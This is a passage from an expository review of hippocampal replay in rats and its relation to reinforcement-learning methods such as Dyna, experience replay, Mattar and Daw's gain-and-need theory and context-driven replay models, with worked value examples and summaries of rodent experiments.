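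Foster and Wilson also suggested that reverse replay might carry value back from a reward along the path that led to it. Suppose the reward sets off a burst of dopamine that fades during the replay. The cells for s5, the place nearest the reward, fire first, when dopamine is at its peak, and the s1 cells fire last, when there is less of it. If the connections from place cells to value-coding neurons grow in proportion to the dopamine present, one replay leaves a gradient of value that rises toward the reward. Replay spends about 50 milliseconds on each place. A dopamine signal with a decay constant of about 475 milliseconds loses 10% in that time, so the relative strengths from s5 back to s1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. Foster and Wilson predicted that dopamine neurons would fire in bursts in time with the ripples, with the gaps between spikes getting longer.

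This proposal gets around the short life of eligibility traces. During the walk, s1 came four seconds before the reward signal, but in the replay it comes only 200 milliseconds after the signal's peak. In this proposal, the order matters because a forward replay would give s1 the most dopamine and s5 the least, and the gradient would lead the rat away from its food.

### Five backups instead of 25

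In the dopamine scheme, the discounting depends on how fast the signal fades. Reverse replay could also carry out the ordinary value backup, one step at a time. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* argues that such backward sweeps could carry value to the earliest event that predicts a reward. It relates them to Dyna, a technique in which a learner trains its value estimates on remembered or simulated experience as well as live experience.

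Suppose the rat has walked the corridor once and stored five transitions. Each records a place, the reward on leaving it, and the next place. All values start at zero, and α = 1, so a backup replaces the old value entirely. With γ = 0.9, a replay in reverse order gives:

V(s5) = 1
V(s4) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
V(s3) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
V(s2) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729
V(s1) = 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656

Reverse replay brings all five places to their true values in five backups. Forward replay moves value back only one place per sweep, as the rat's walks did, so it needs five sweeps, or 25 backups, of which 20 change nothing.

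Each step uses one stored transition and the current value of the next place. Like backpropagation through time, the sweep runs backwards over a stored record, but it sends back a prediction of reward instead of a derivative, so it does not require information about how the network's state at s4 produced its state at s5. The reverse order only saves time, since the same backups in any order would reach the same values if the rat repeated them enough, whereas backpropagation can only run in reverse.

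The saving is much smaller if α is less than 1. With α = 0.5, every step passes on only half of what it could:

| Place | Reverse, α = 1, one sweep | Reverse, α = 0.5, one sweep | Reverse, α = 0.5, five sweeps | Forward, α = 0.5, five sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.656 | 0.021 | 0.328 | 0.021 |
| s2 | 0.729 | 0.046 | 0.464 | 0.137 |
| s3 | 0.810 | 0.101 | 0.626 | 0.405 |
| s4 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.802 | 0.731 |
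| s5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

After one reverse sweep, s1 has 3% of its true value, because the reward has been halved five times on the way. With the same step size, the fading traces described in the previous section brought s1 to 0.215 after one walk, without replay. Repeated reverse sweeps build up value faster than forward ones. Five take s1 to half its true value, and ten take it to 91%.

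Ten sweeps of a quarter of a second each would fit into a short pause, but rats do not seem to replay that often. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, reverse replays became more frequent at an end of the track where the reward was larger, though even there they occurred only about 0.013 times per second, or roughly once every 80 seconds. Detection methods probably miss some replays. Still, if each replay changes the stored values much, the brain must be using an α closer to 1 or a method more efficient than one-step backups.

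Setting α to 1 is risky if the reward is unreliable. If the food comes on only half the walks, each replay would set the value of s1 to 0.656 or 0, depending on whether the replayed walk was rewarded. Replaying one rewarded walk many times with a smaller α is no better. After ten sweeps, the value of s1 would be 0.597, when its true value is 0.328.

A better remedy is to carry the reward back along the sweep, as TD(λ) does. The value of each place moves towards a blend of the next place's new value and the return carried back from further along the path. With λ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, one reverse sweep raises the value of s1 to 0.267, compared with 0.021 for one-step updates. The learner needs to store only one extra number during the replay.

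### Lin's backward lessons

Lin (1992) used reverse replay in machine learning fourteen years before Foster and Wilson's recordings. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, he thought it wasteful for learning programs to use each experience once and then discard it. His agents stored each experience as a state, an action, the next state and the reward. They grouped these experiences into "lessons", each running from the start of a game to its end, and replayed the lessons backwards so that credit would travel faster.

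The agents lived in a grid of 25 by 25 cells with 15 pieces of food, some obstacles and four enemies that tended to chase them. They could see only their immediate surroundings. After each game, an agent replayed lessons picked at random from its latest 100, with a preference for recent ones. The number replayed fell from 12 to 4 as training went on. Agents with replay learned significantly faster than agents without it, but after 300 games the two kinds performed about equally well, so replay had mainly reduced the experience needed to learn. Replay also beat a method that learned to predict the world and practised on its predictions, because those were often wrong early on. Lin did not run the same agents with forward replay, so his results don't show how much of the benefit came from the backward order.

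Lin also set out conditions under which replay helps. The world must not change quickly, or old lessons become misleading. Agents should not repeat one lesson too often, as the lucky walk illustrates. They should replay only actions they would still choose, or an old mistake keeps lowering the value of a good position. In his agents, replay assigned credit only across time, and backpropagation still changed the networks' weights.

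### How cells could use a reversed sequence

The rat needs to walk the path forwards, so replaying it backwards is not enough. If reverse replay strengthened only the connections it travelled along, those would be the ones from s5 to s4 and from s4 to s3, which lead away from the reward. Haga and Fukai (2018), in *Recurrent network model for learning goal-directed sequences through reverse replay*, propose how it could instead strengthen the connections that lead towards the reward.

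The model represents CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose cells connect densely to one another and which probably generates most replay. Its two main parts are a symmetric learning rule and short-term depression. The learning rule is based on experiments that found that connections in CA3 grow stronger when two cells fire close together, whichever fires first. On its own, this rule would strengthen the connections in both directions equally. In short-term depression, a cell that fires several times in quick succession runs low on neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries its signal across the synapse.

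During a reverse replay, a small packet of activity moves along the line of cells. Suppose it is passing from s3 to s2. The s2 cells at the front have just begun firing and still have plenty of transmitter, while the s3 cells at the back are still active but have nearly run out. In the model, a connection grows according to how much transmitter the sending cell releases and how active the receiving cell is. The connection from s2 to s3 therefore grows a lot, while the connection from s3 to s2 grows little because s3 has little transmitter left to release. Although the packet moves towards s1, the connections it strengthens most are those that lead towards s5 and the reward.

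Haga and Fukai checked that the effect did not depend on particular settings. When each simulated cell fired four or five spikes with average gaps under 20 milliseconds, connections pointing against the direction in which activity travelled always strengthened more than those pointing along it. The effect was weaker at the slower firing rates that place cells show during running, so in this model a few fast replays can overwrite the changes made during the run.

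The researchers then simulated an animal running through a W-shaped maze from the middle arm to each outer arm in turn, with a reward in only one of them. To match the experiments, they made replays start more often at the reward. From the fifth trial on, sequences that began in the middle arm headed for the rewarded arm. Most sequences that began at the end of the unrewarded arm also went to the reward, along a route the simulated animal had never taken in a single run. When they removed the reward, or stopped transmitter depletion from affecting learning, the network no longer formed a map leading to the reward.

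Each connection in this model changes using only signals available at that connection, so learning needs no gradient through time and no backward pass through layers. But the model learns which way activity should flow rather than values, and it never calculates a prediction error. Haga and Fukai leave its mathematical relation to temporal-difference learning for future work. The model also avoids much of the structural problem by giving every place its own cells, as a table gives every place its own entry.

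The weakest point of Haga and Fukai's model is its symmetric plasticity rule. Reich, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Forward and reverse delay-driven hippocampal replay without symmetric plasticity*, cite newer evidence that plasticity in CA3 is symmetric only in familiar places and highly asymmetric in new ones. Under asymmetric plasticity, a connection grows if the sending cell fires first and weakens if it fires second. When Haga and Fukai tried an asymmetric rule, transmitter depletion did not reverse this effect except under narrow conditions, such as 15 spikes per cell. On a new track, where a rat has the most to learn, reverse replay would then strengthen the path leading away from the reward.

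Reich and colleagues show that reverse replay can happen without symmetric connections. Their network is a ring of neurons that respond to one another's activity after a delay of five milliseconds. After learning a pattern in one direction, it could sustain the pattern in either direction at several speeds, even after a single noisy exposure. A brief input in the reverse direction could start a reverse replay. This removes one reason for believing in symmetric plasticity. The study does not explain how reverse replay could teach the forward path, because it did not model what replay changes.

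Alternatively, the hippocampus could supply the sequences and other regions could learn from them. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations of previous navigation sequences* (Cazin, Llofriu Alonso and colleagues, 2019) models replay as snippets, usually of ten steps. The model first spreads value from the food along the rat's stored path with one-step backups, then favours snippets from places with high value. These snippets train a second network representing the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Its internal connections are random and fixed. Only its output connections learn, by predicting the next place in a snippet, so no error has to travel back through the network's past states.

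Cazin and colleagues built a model inspired by a task in which rats learn efficient routes between five baited feeders. They trained it on three routes, each containing a different part of the best route and some detours. The model joined the good parts into the best route, which it had never seen whole. When the researchers flipped one of the training routes, so that its useful part ran in the wrong direction, the model made fewer errors with half the replayed snippets reversed than with none reversed. On a looped track, replaying everything in reverse was as bad as never reversing, because the errors moved to the other side of the loop. Mixtures with 25% to 75% reverse replay worked best.

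These results concern finding routes, and the model assumes a lot of replay, about a thousand snippets between two trials. That would require a single ripple to contain several independent snippets, which no experiment has observed.

### Where the sweep goes wrong

Reverse replay works less well over long paths, even when every memory is correct. Lin found that value backups with neural networks could hardly carry credit accurately over more than about 20 steps, because each estimate includes the errors of the one after it. If every backup came out 5% too low, the value 20 steps back would be 64% too low. A typical replay also covers only two to six seconds of movement, so a one-minute path would need at least ten of them. Longer replays occur as strings of ripples, each covering one segment of the path. But if the segments come in the wrong order, value can't pass between them until the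 next round, as in forward replay.

Branches cause a different problem. Suppose a side passage at s3 leads to a dead end, and the rat remembers walks along both routes. With α = 1, replaying the rewarded route sets the value of s3 to 0.81, and replaying the dead end sets it to 0. This is why Lin restricted replay to actions the agent would still choose. Storing a separate value for each action at s3 also helps. Neither remedy gives the lamp at s1 any credit, however many reverse replays occur, because lit and unlit walks look the same from s2 on, so both versions of s1 copy their value from the same s2.

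Replay can also misrepresent the path. Besides showing routes the animal has never taken, it is sometimes biased away from recent ones, according to *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*. If a replay jumped straight from s5 to s1, s1 would get a value of 0.9 instead of 0.656. If the memory of going from s3 to s4 were missing, s3, s2 and s1 would all stay at zero. Even a correct memory can mislead the animal once the reward has moved. In an open-field version of Haga and Fukai's model, simulated animals that had learned the old reward location took longer to find a reward in a new place than animals that had learned nothing, because they kept searching around the old location.

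Finally, a sequence of places contains no values, so something else has to store the value estimates and update them during the replay. Foster and Wilson proposed that the neurons that place cells connect to do this, with dopamine as the teaching signal. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* likewise treats reinforcement learning as spread over a circuit that includes the hippocampus, the striatum and the midbrain region that supplies dopamine. The learning mechanism must also take account of the replay's direction, because the next place on the path fires just before the current one in a reverse replay and just after it in a forward replay. Cazin and colleagues' value rule always copies from the place that fired before, so during forward snippets it gives value to places the rat reached only after the food. This does little harm in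 an open arena, where the rat can turn round, but on a one-way path it would credit events that came too late to have caused the reward.

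## Which memories are replayed, and whether value decides

A rat that stops for a few seconds has time to replay only a few of its many memories. The mechanisms in the previous section concern what a replay could do once it has started, but they don't explain why one path is replayed rather than another.

In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that an animal should replay whichever memory would bring it the most extra reward. Their simulated agent, a version of Dyna, learns from both live and remembered steps. Each memory is a single step, as in Lin's agents, and the agent builds a replayed sequence by picking steps one at a time.

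### Gain and need

Suppose a backup changes the value of one action at place s, and the rat then behaves differently at s. Everywhere else it behaves as before. Its future differs from what it would have been only when it reaches s, and the difference is the same amount of reward each time. Adding up these differences, with later visits counting for less, gives the worth of the backup:

worth = gain × need

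Gain is the extra reward per visit from the changed choice. Need is the expected discounted number of future visits. In symbols:

gain = Σ [π_new(a) − π_old(a)] Q_new(a)

need = Σ γⁱ P(the rat is at s after i steps)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a at s, before or after the backup, and Q_new(a) is the value of that action after the backup. The first sum runs over the actions at s and the second over all future steps i.

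A greedy rat always picks the action with the highest value. At a junction it values left at 0.5 and right at 0.6, so it goes right. A backup then raises the value of left to 0.9. The rat now goes left and expects 0.9 instead of 0.6, so the gain is 0.3. If the rat is certain to visit the junction once, two steps from now, and γ = 0.9, the need is about 0.8 and the backup is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

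Other backups at the same junction show how gain differs from surprise:

| Backup | Change in value | Gain for a greedy rat |
|---|---|---|
| Left from 0.5 to 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| Left from 0.5 to 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Right from 0.6 to 0.9 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Right from 0.6 to 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

Learning that the action the rat already prefers is better than expected doesn't change what it does, and neither does learning that the action it avoids is worse than expected, so both backups are worth nothing. *Replay in minds and machines* (Wittkuhn, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes some artificial agents that instead pick episodes by the size of the prediction error. Such an agent would rank three of these four backups equally.

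Mattar and Daw's agent picks higher-valued actions more often but sometimes tries the others. With their settings, raising the value of going right from 0.6 to 0.9 increases how often the agent goes right from 62% to 88%, and the gain is about 0.10.

### Reverse after a reward, forward before a run

In the corridor described so far, the rat has no choices, so no backup can change its behaviour and every gain is zero. Now suppose that it can turn back at each place, and that it chooses between actions of equal value with equal probability. On its first walk it finds the reward, and the live backup assigns a value of 1 to going forward from s5. All the other values are still zero.

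Only one memory now has gain, the step from s4 to s5. Replaying it raises the value of going on at s4 to 0.9. The rat would have gone on half the time and now always will, so the gain is 0.45. Replaying any other step would copy a zero. Once s4 has a value, only the step from s3 to s4 would change a choice, with a gain of 0.405. The step from s2 to s3 comes next. The agent therefore replays the steps in reverse order, although it has no rule for going backwards and only ever picks the best single step. This happens only if the rat expects to walk down the corridor again, since need would otherwise be zero.

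In an open field, a rat can reach each place by many different steps, so a replay sweep guided by gain alone would spread out in all directions. Need is higher for steps on the route the rat expects to take next time, so the sweep keeps to a path.

Before a run, if the rat knows the corridor well, the gains are small and similar everywhere, so need determines the order of replay. The rat's position has a need of 1, the next place 0.9 and the one after 0.81, so replay begins where the rat stands and moves ahead of it. One-step backups in this order would be nearly useless, as the forward sweeps in the previous section showed, so Mattar and Daw let the agent extend its last backup. When it replays the next step along the path, it also updates every action it has already replayed in that sequence, adding up the rewards on the way. A forward sweep of five steps makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 updates,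 and the last step brings the reward to all five places at once. For such a backup, the agent adds up the gains of all the actions it updates and multiplies the total by the need of the last place.

Mattar and Daw simulated an agent on a track with ten places in each direction and in a six-by-nine field with walls. The agent made 20 backups at the start of each run and 20 at the end. It learned faster than an agent without replay or one that replayed memories at random. Forward sequences came mostly before runs and reverse sequences mostly after them, as in recordings from rats, although Mattar and Daw had not fitted any parameters to those recordings.

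They then changed the reward on half of the runs. When it was four times larger, reverse replay increased and forward replay stayed about the same. When the reward was missing, reverse replay almost disappeared. A missing reward is a large prediction error, but the track offered no better action, so carrying the error back to earlier places could not improve the agent's choices. A shock had the opposite effect, and the agent often replayed the place where it had happened, because staying put is better than walking into a shock.

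In this theory, replay becomes rarer with experience because gain shrinks as the values settle. But experience also concentrates need on the habitual route, so the replays that still occur are more likely to include the places the agent visits most. This fits the finding in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor, 2023) that sleeping rats replayed a track more the more laps they had run on it, and less the more familiar it was.

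### The cost of knowing in advance

The main objection is that the agent has to know how useful a backup will be before making it. Need can come from the successor representation, a table of how often the animal can expect to visit each place from where it is now, which some researchers think the hippocampus stores anyway. But to calculate gain, the agent has to work out the new value, derive the new choice from it and compare that choice with the old one. In the track simulation, the agent has 80 memories (20 places with four actions each) and repeats the comparison after every backup, about 1,600 trial updates per pause. Once it has calculated a gain, it already has the new value and could simply store it.

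Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, object to the idea that value decides which memories are replayed because of how synapses learn. Biological learning rules change connections in response to activity. To choose by value, a network would have to try out a change for each stored memory, record how well it worked and leave its connections as they were, and no known rule does this.

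Mattar and Daw present their theory as normative. It describes which memories an ideal agent would replay, and they do not claim that it describes how a brain finds them. They call their rule for computing gain unrealistic and expect the brain to approximate it. On that reading, a match between the theory and neural recordings shows that replay is useful in the way the theory describes, but it is not evidence that any part of the brain computes gain.

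The theory has gaps even as an ideal. The agent judges each backup by its own effect and ignores what it might make possible later. Mattar and Daw also gave every memory a minimum gain of 10⁻¹⁰, so that the agent would use all its backups even when it had nothing to learn. Diekmann and Cheng point out that the program adds up this minimum over every action in an extended sequence, which favours long sequences for no good reason. If need falls by a tenth with each step, the tenth step of a forward sequence is worth almost four times as much as a fresh backup at the agent's own position. When Diekmann and Cheng counted the minimum only once, the model produced fewer sequences during simulated sleep, so some of its forward replay may come from this detail of the program.

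The theory also assumes that the agent knows its environment completely. Suppose a rat knows that one feeder gives food on 51% of visits, and expects a second, unfamiliar feeder to do so on around 50%. Mattar and Daw's agent would treat both rates as certain. Its replay would favour the first feeder and give the second no extra value for what a visit might reveal, such as a true rate of 80%. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extends gain and need to this case by letting the agent replay its own possible future beliefs as well as places. These beliefs form a tree, with one branch for a success at the second feeder and another for a failure. Backups along the branches carry back the value of what the rat could learn, which makes trying the second feeder the better choice. The agent also stops replaying when the best remaining backup is worth less than a set threshold, instead of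 after a fixed number of backups. But the tree grows exponentially with depth, so Antonov and Dayan cut it off after a few steps. The extension adds to the calculations that critics already find implausible.

Some recordings seem to conflict with the theory's basic idea, because the destinations that animals replay lag behind their current goals. In *Prioritizing replay when future goals are unknown* (2024), Daw and three colleagues suggest that replay helps build a map of routes that the animal could use for future goals. If so, an update can be worth making even when it doesn't change the animal's next run.

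### Replay that follows context

Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro reject the idea that value determines which memories are replayed. In *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, they adapt a psychological model of how people recall lists of words. The model has items, which here are places, and a context that drifts as the animal moves. This context is a blend of the contexts of recent places, with the latest weighted most heavily.

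Suppose each place in the corridor begins with its own context feature. With the model's settings, the context at s3 on the first walk contains 0.75 of s3's feature, 0.50 of s2's and 0.33 of s1's. The model then strengthens the links between s3 and this context in both directions, so each can bring back the other. Because neighbouring places have similar contexts, they become indirectly linked.

Reward acts only by changing the speed of this learning. The links form at a rate of 1.0 for an ordinary place, 1.5 for a rewarded one and 2.0 for one with a large reward. The rate also falls with each session, so learning is faster in new places than in familiar ones.

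The model then replays places one at a time. During waking rest, replay is most likely to start at the animal's location, because of the context there. During sleep, it starts at a random place. Each replayed place brings back its context, which activates other places according to the strength of their links. The model randomly picks one it has not yet replayed, with strongly activated places more likely, and the new place's context blends into the current one. Replay has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step, and it also ends if a memory unrelated to the task intrudes.

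A rat resting at s1 can only go forwards, and one resting at s5 can only go backwards, which explains why forward replay is more common before a run and reverse replay after it. The model doesn't need gain to explain the effect of reward on reverse replay either. After one walk, the context of s5 would lead next to s4 about 68% of the time with no reward at s5, 76% with an ordinary reward, and 80% with a large one. This is because reward speeds learning, which ties s5 more tightly to the context it shares with s4. A replay starting at s1 benefits much less, since the reward does not affect the links of the places before s5.

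In sleep, when replay can start anywhere, the model tends to run forwards because the context of s3 contributed to the contexts of s4 and s5 but not to that of s2, which the rat visited before s3. With equal learning rates, a replay at s3 is more than twice as likely to continue to s4 as to s2. Mattar and Daw's agent would instead produce mostly reverse sequences until its behaviour settled.

Zhou and colleagues also assume that places that were highly active during the preceding experience are less likely to start a replay, which stops the model from replaying its strongest memories over and over. They use this assumption to explain why rats that have run in only one arm of a maze often replay the other arm. It also makes replay rarer with practice, while the stronger links make each sequence longer. About half a percent of the model's replay events include shortcuts the animal has never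 taken.

The two accounts agree about a simple track with a reward at the end. They differ elsewhere:

| Situation | Gain and need | Context links |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is halfway along an arm | Mostly reverse replay | Forward and reverse replay more balanced |
| The reward changes on a path with no choices | No change in replay | Replay changes with the reward |
| A striking event is neither good nor bad | No extra replay unless it changes a choice | Extra replay, as with a reward |
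| The animal practises one task for many sessions | Reverse replay falls more than forward | Both fall together |
| A path has nothing to do with the current goal | Little replay | Replay continues, often of paths not run lately |

Zhou and colleagues cite recordings that support the context account for rewards halfway along an arm, practice, and paths unrelated to the goal. A path without choices and a neutral but striking event would make cleaner tests, because an experimenter could change only the reward or the event.

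Their model also makes convenient assumptions. It uses the same parameters in every simulation, but the researchers chose the starting strengths of the links to match the proportions of forward and reverse replay in recordings. They do not model the inhibition that holds back well-practised places, and they say its biological basis still needs investigating. They also fix the number of replay periods in advance, so the model can explain which memories an animal replays but not when.

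The model stores no values, but it can still behave as though credit had reached earlier events. In a simulation based on a human experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model learned six sequences that led from three starting items to two end items. One end item then brought a reward. After a simulated rest, each of the other starting items more strongly activated the path to the rewarded end, although the model had never been rewarded on those paths. The rewarded item had reactivated the items linked to it, and replay had strengthened those links.

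However, an animal cannot decide what to do from the strength of these links alone. Punishments also speed up learning in this model, so a shock at s5 would link s5 to the places before it much as food would. A rat that simply followed its strongest links would walk towards both food and shocks. Something outside the model has to record how good or bad the outcome was. The context account could therefore be right about why reverse sequences occur even if animals learn through value backups.

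### Approximating the worth of a memory

The agent may not need an exact gain to replay useful memories, since a live prediction error is available without a trial update. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* reports that a learning model whose replay favoured large prediction errors fitted rats' choices better than models with no replay, random replay or replay biased towards reward. The comparison did not include a model whose replay favoured gain.

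Diekmann and Cheng go further and drop value from the ranking almost entirely. After replaying one step, their model gives every stored step e a priority:

priority(e) = strength(e) × similarity(e) × [1 − inhibition(e)]

Strength increases each time the agent experiences the step, and also when the agent finds a reward nearby. Similarity measures how close e is to the step just replayed, taking account of walls. Inhibition keeps replay from staying on the same steps. It is 1 immediately after a step is replayed and shrinks by a tenth with each further replay, so the step's priority is 0, then 10%, then 19% of its normal value.

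The meaning of "close" depends on the mode. In reverse mode, a step is close if it ended where the last replayed step began. After the step out of s5, the model replays the step from s4 to s5, then the one from s3 to s4, and so on back to s1. In the default mode, a step is close if it began near where the last one began. This produces sequences in both directions, usually forward at the start of a run and reverse at the end once the agent knows the environment. Only the default mode generated shortcuts in the simulations.

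Diekmann and Cheng tested their model on a track, in an open field and in a labyrinth. In reverse mode it learned nearly as fast as Mattar and Daw's agent and much faster than an agent with random replay. Early in learning, many of the steps it replayed were the ones that would have improved behaviour most. The default mode was only slightly better than random replay. Diekmann and Cheng suggest that an animal switches between the two modes. In their combined version, large recent prediction errors make the reverse mode more likely, and this version learned about as well as the reverse mode alone.

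These results weaken one argument for gain. If replay speeds up learning as an ideal agent's would, the brain might be estimating the worth of each memory, or it might be following familiar steps backwards from a surprising event. The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a reward is reduced. In the combined model, reducing or increasing the reward causes prediction errors, which lead to more reverse replay. In recordings, reverse replay falls when the reward shrinks, as Mattar and Daw's theory predicts. Diekmann and Cheng acknowledge that their model cannot explain this difference. It also cannot explain why rats favour paths they have not run recently.

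A brain could also learn from experience which kinds of replay improve later performance. *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, NeurIPS 2025) describes a controller that does this. It alternates between "wake" phases, in which a simpler agent performs a task and stores new memories, and "sleep" phases, in which the controller decides how that agent should learn. The controller's only reward is the agent's performance after sleep.

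One task was a six-by-six maze in which one wall moved in every wake phase. The agent stored 50 walks through the new maze. The controller then chose three actions, each of which could train the agent on the stored walks, use them to update a model of the maze, or train the agent on 200 imaginary walks through that model. The controller learned to update the model first and then train the agent on imaginary walks. With this strategy, the agent reached its goal 82% of the time, compared with 16% when it replayed only the stored walks, which were too few to learn from directly.

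The best choice depended on the task. In a second simulation, the learner classified pictures of clothing. When each day's pictures covered all ten types of clothing, the controller learned to replay the stored pictures, which gave 41% accuracy against 36% for generated ones. When each day brought only two types, replaying the day's pictures made the learner forget the other types. The controller then switched to generated pictures of every type it had seen, which raised accuracy from 17% to 31%.

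Choosing individual memories requires an estimate of their worth, as in Mattar and Daw's theory. Spens and colleagues measure how much a small sample of examples improves the learner, then train a second network to predict the worth of the rest. In the maze, the sample was 50 of the 576 possible pairs of start and goal. Selecting imaginary walks this way raised the success rate from 82% to 87%, while choosing the longest routes lowered it to 74%. Estimated worth was higher for pairs whose shortest route had changed with the latest wall. With the pictures, typical examples were worth most at first and unusual ones later, so the best memory to replay depended on how much the learner already knew.

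This controller takes a lot of computation to run, and in the picture task it needs a separate set of labelled examples to measure improvement. The controller and the maze solver are both deep networks that learn by gradients, so the model addresses which experiences to learn from but doesn't explain how a brain could change the right connections. It also only partly answers the objection to gain. It needs fifty trial updates instead of 576, but a brain would still have to make them without disturbing the synapses it was testing.

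## What recordings and interventions in rodents show

Theories of replay rely heavily on recordings from rats. A recording can show that replay changes when a reward changes, but not that the rat learned anything from the replay. To test that, researchers have to interfere with replay and see what the animal does afterwards. Many laboratories have recorded replay near a reward, but far fewer have altered it, and only a handful have altered which memory it contains.

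### More chocolate, more reverse replay

If reverse replay carries value back from a reward, a larger reward should produce more reverse replay. In 2016 Ellen Ambrose, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster tested this in rats that ran back and forth along a straight track with liquid chocolate at both ends. Sleep Review describes two experiments with five rats. In one, the researchers increased the chocolate on certain runs, and in the other they reduced it. They recorded more than 100 place cells at a time. *Brain Uses Backward Instant Replay to Recall Important Travel Routes*, from Neuroscience News, reports that the rats normally produced about as many forward replays as reverse ones. When the reward changed, the number of reverse replays rose or fell with it, while forward replays stayed the same in number.

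Mattar and Daw's agent does the same, so the result supports the value account. But it also fits the model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, which stores no values. In that model, a reward only strengthens the links between a place and its context. The task can't separate the two accounts because a rat on a straight track has one route and soon knows where the chocolate is, so more replay could hardly have improved its choices.

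Kleinman and Foster later repeated the result and tested whether the brain's reward signal is responsible for it. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, seven rats collected 0.1 ml of chocolate from each end of a track. After 10 to 20 laps, the amount at one end quadrupled without warning, and it later returned to normal. Four of the rats had received a virus that made dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region, produce an engineered receptor, so that an injected drug could quiet those neurons. The other three had received a virus without the receptor, and the drug had no apparent effect on their ripples.

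The table gives the number of reverse replays per 1,000 seconds of stopping in the rats with the receptor. One of the four rats had too few electrodes for this analysis.

| Track | Injection | End of track | Equal rewards | Unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Saline | Larger reward | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| Familiar | Drug | Larger reward | 3.3 | 13.9 |
| New | Saline | Larger reward | 1.9 | 12.1 |
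| New | Drug | Larger reward | 5.3 | 11.6 |
| New | Drug | Unchanged reward | 17.3 | 24.9 |

Quadrupling the reward led to roughly four to six times as many reverse replays, except on new tracks with the drug. There, reverse replay doubled at the end with more chocolate, but it also seemed to rise at the other end, though that rise could have been due to chance. The gap between the two ends hardly changed (from 12 to 13 in favour of the unchanged end), so replay was no longer specific to the better place. On new tracks, the drug also shrank the difference in ripple rate between the two ends by about two thirds.

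The ventral tegmental area therefore seems to help direct replay to the right place when the surroundings are new. On familiar tracks, the rats managed without its normal activity. Kleinman and Foster suggest that the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that also supplies dopamine, may compensate. They did not measure how much the drug reduced the neurons' firing. In earlier work in other brain areas, the same receptor cut firing to about 60% of normal, so the remaining signal might have been enough on familiar tracks.

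Foster and Wilson originally proposed that dopamine acts as a teaching signal during replay, which requires dopamine neurons to be active at the right moment. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* compared the activity of midbrain neurons with the places that rats replayed while pausing at reward sites. The midbrain response came about 84 milliseconds after the ripple. If a reverse replay spends 50 milliseconds on each place, a signal triggered by s5 would arrive while the cells for s4 or s3 were firing. Those are the places that should gain value from s5, so the delay is in a useful range. The recordings don't show that any connection changed as a result.

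Kleinman and Foster also asked whether the ripple rate follows the value of a place or the prediction error. They kept the reward at one end at 0.2 ml and varied the other between 0 and 0.8 ml from lap to lap. For the same current reward, a larger reward on the previous visit should raise the ripple rate if the rate follows value, because the place has a better record. It should lower the rate if the rate follows prediction error, because the rat expected more. The rate tended to be lower after larger previous rewards, but the correlation was only −0.08 after saline and −0.11 after the drug, and only the second was statistically significant. The previous reward accounted for about 1% of the variation that remained once the current reward was controlled for, and the current reward had a much larger effect.

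### Reward and surprise on a three-armed maze

Early in learning, rewards are also surprising, so an increase in replay after rewards may really be a response to prediction errors. In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, Roscow and three colleagues designed a maze to separate the two. Its three arms gave sugar water on 75%, 50% and 25% of visits, and a rat got nothing for entering the same arm twice in a row. Once a rat knows these odds, a reward produces a prediction error of 0.25 in the best arm and 0.75 in the worst.

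Six rats trained for 22 daily sessions of about 45 trials. After session 15 the researchers widened the odds to 87.5% and 12.5%, and for the last two sessions they swapped the best and worst arms. The rats came to prefer the better arms. After the swap, the share of best choices fell to about half.

The researchers then fitted a learning model to each rat's choices. The model keeps a value for each of the nine combinations of the arm just visited and the arm chosen next, and it replayed up to 100 stored trials between sessions. The researchers tested four ways of choosing these trials: at random, in proportion to reward, in proportion to recent prediction error, or always from the combination with the largest recent error, positive or negative. Only the last method predicted the rats' choices significantly better than a model with no replay, and it did so even with a single replayed trial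 between sessions. It gave the best fit for four of the rats, while replay in proportion to error fitted the other two best. When the researchers shuffled the order of the trials, no kind of replay helped, so the advantage came from how the rats learned over time and not from their average preferences.

This is behavioural evidence that something between sessions favours surprising trials. It doesn't settle the dispute over gain, because the comparison didn't include gain, although this maze could have been used to distinguish gain from surprise. A reward in the worst arm is a large surprise, but one such reward would rarely make a rat prefer that arm, so replaying it would have almost no gain. The task also requires little temporal credit assignment, because the reward comes at the end of the arm the rat has just chosen.

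Roscow and colleagues trained three more rats on the same task and recorded 617 cells in CA1 and 1,406 in the ventral striatum, a region that stores the value of places and actions. They checked whether pairs of cells that fired together in the maze also fired together during ripples in the two hours of rest afterwards, allowing for any tendency to do so before the task. They did not look for replayed paths. For pairs within the striatum, activity in the maze explained 32% of the variation in activity during that rest, compared with 10% in a control calculation that swaps the rest periods before and after the task. For pairs in CA1 the figures were 24% and 17%, and for pairs with one cell in each region, 9% and 4%.

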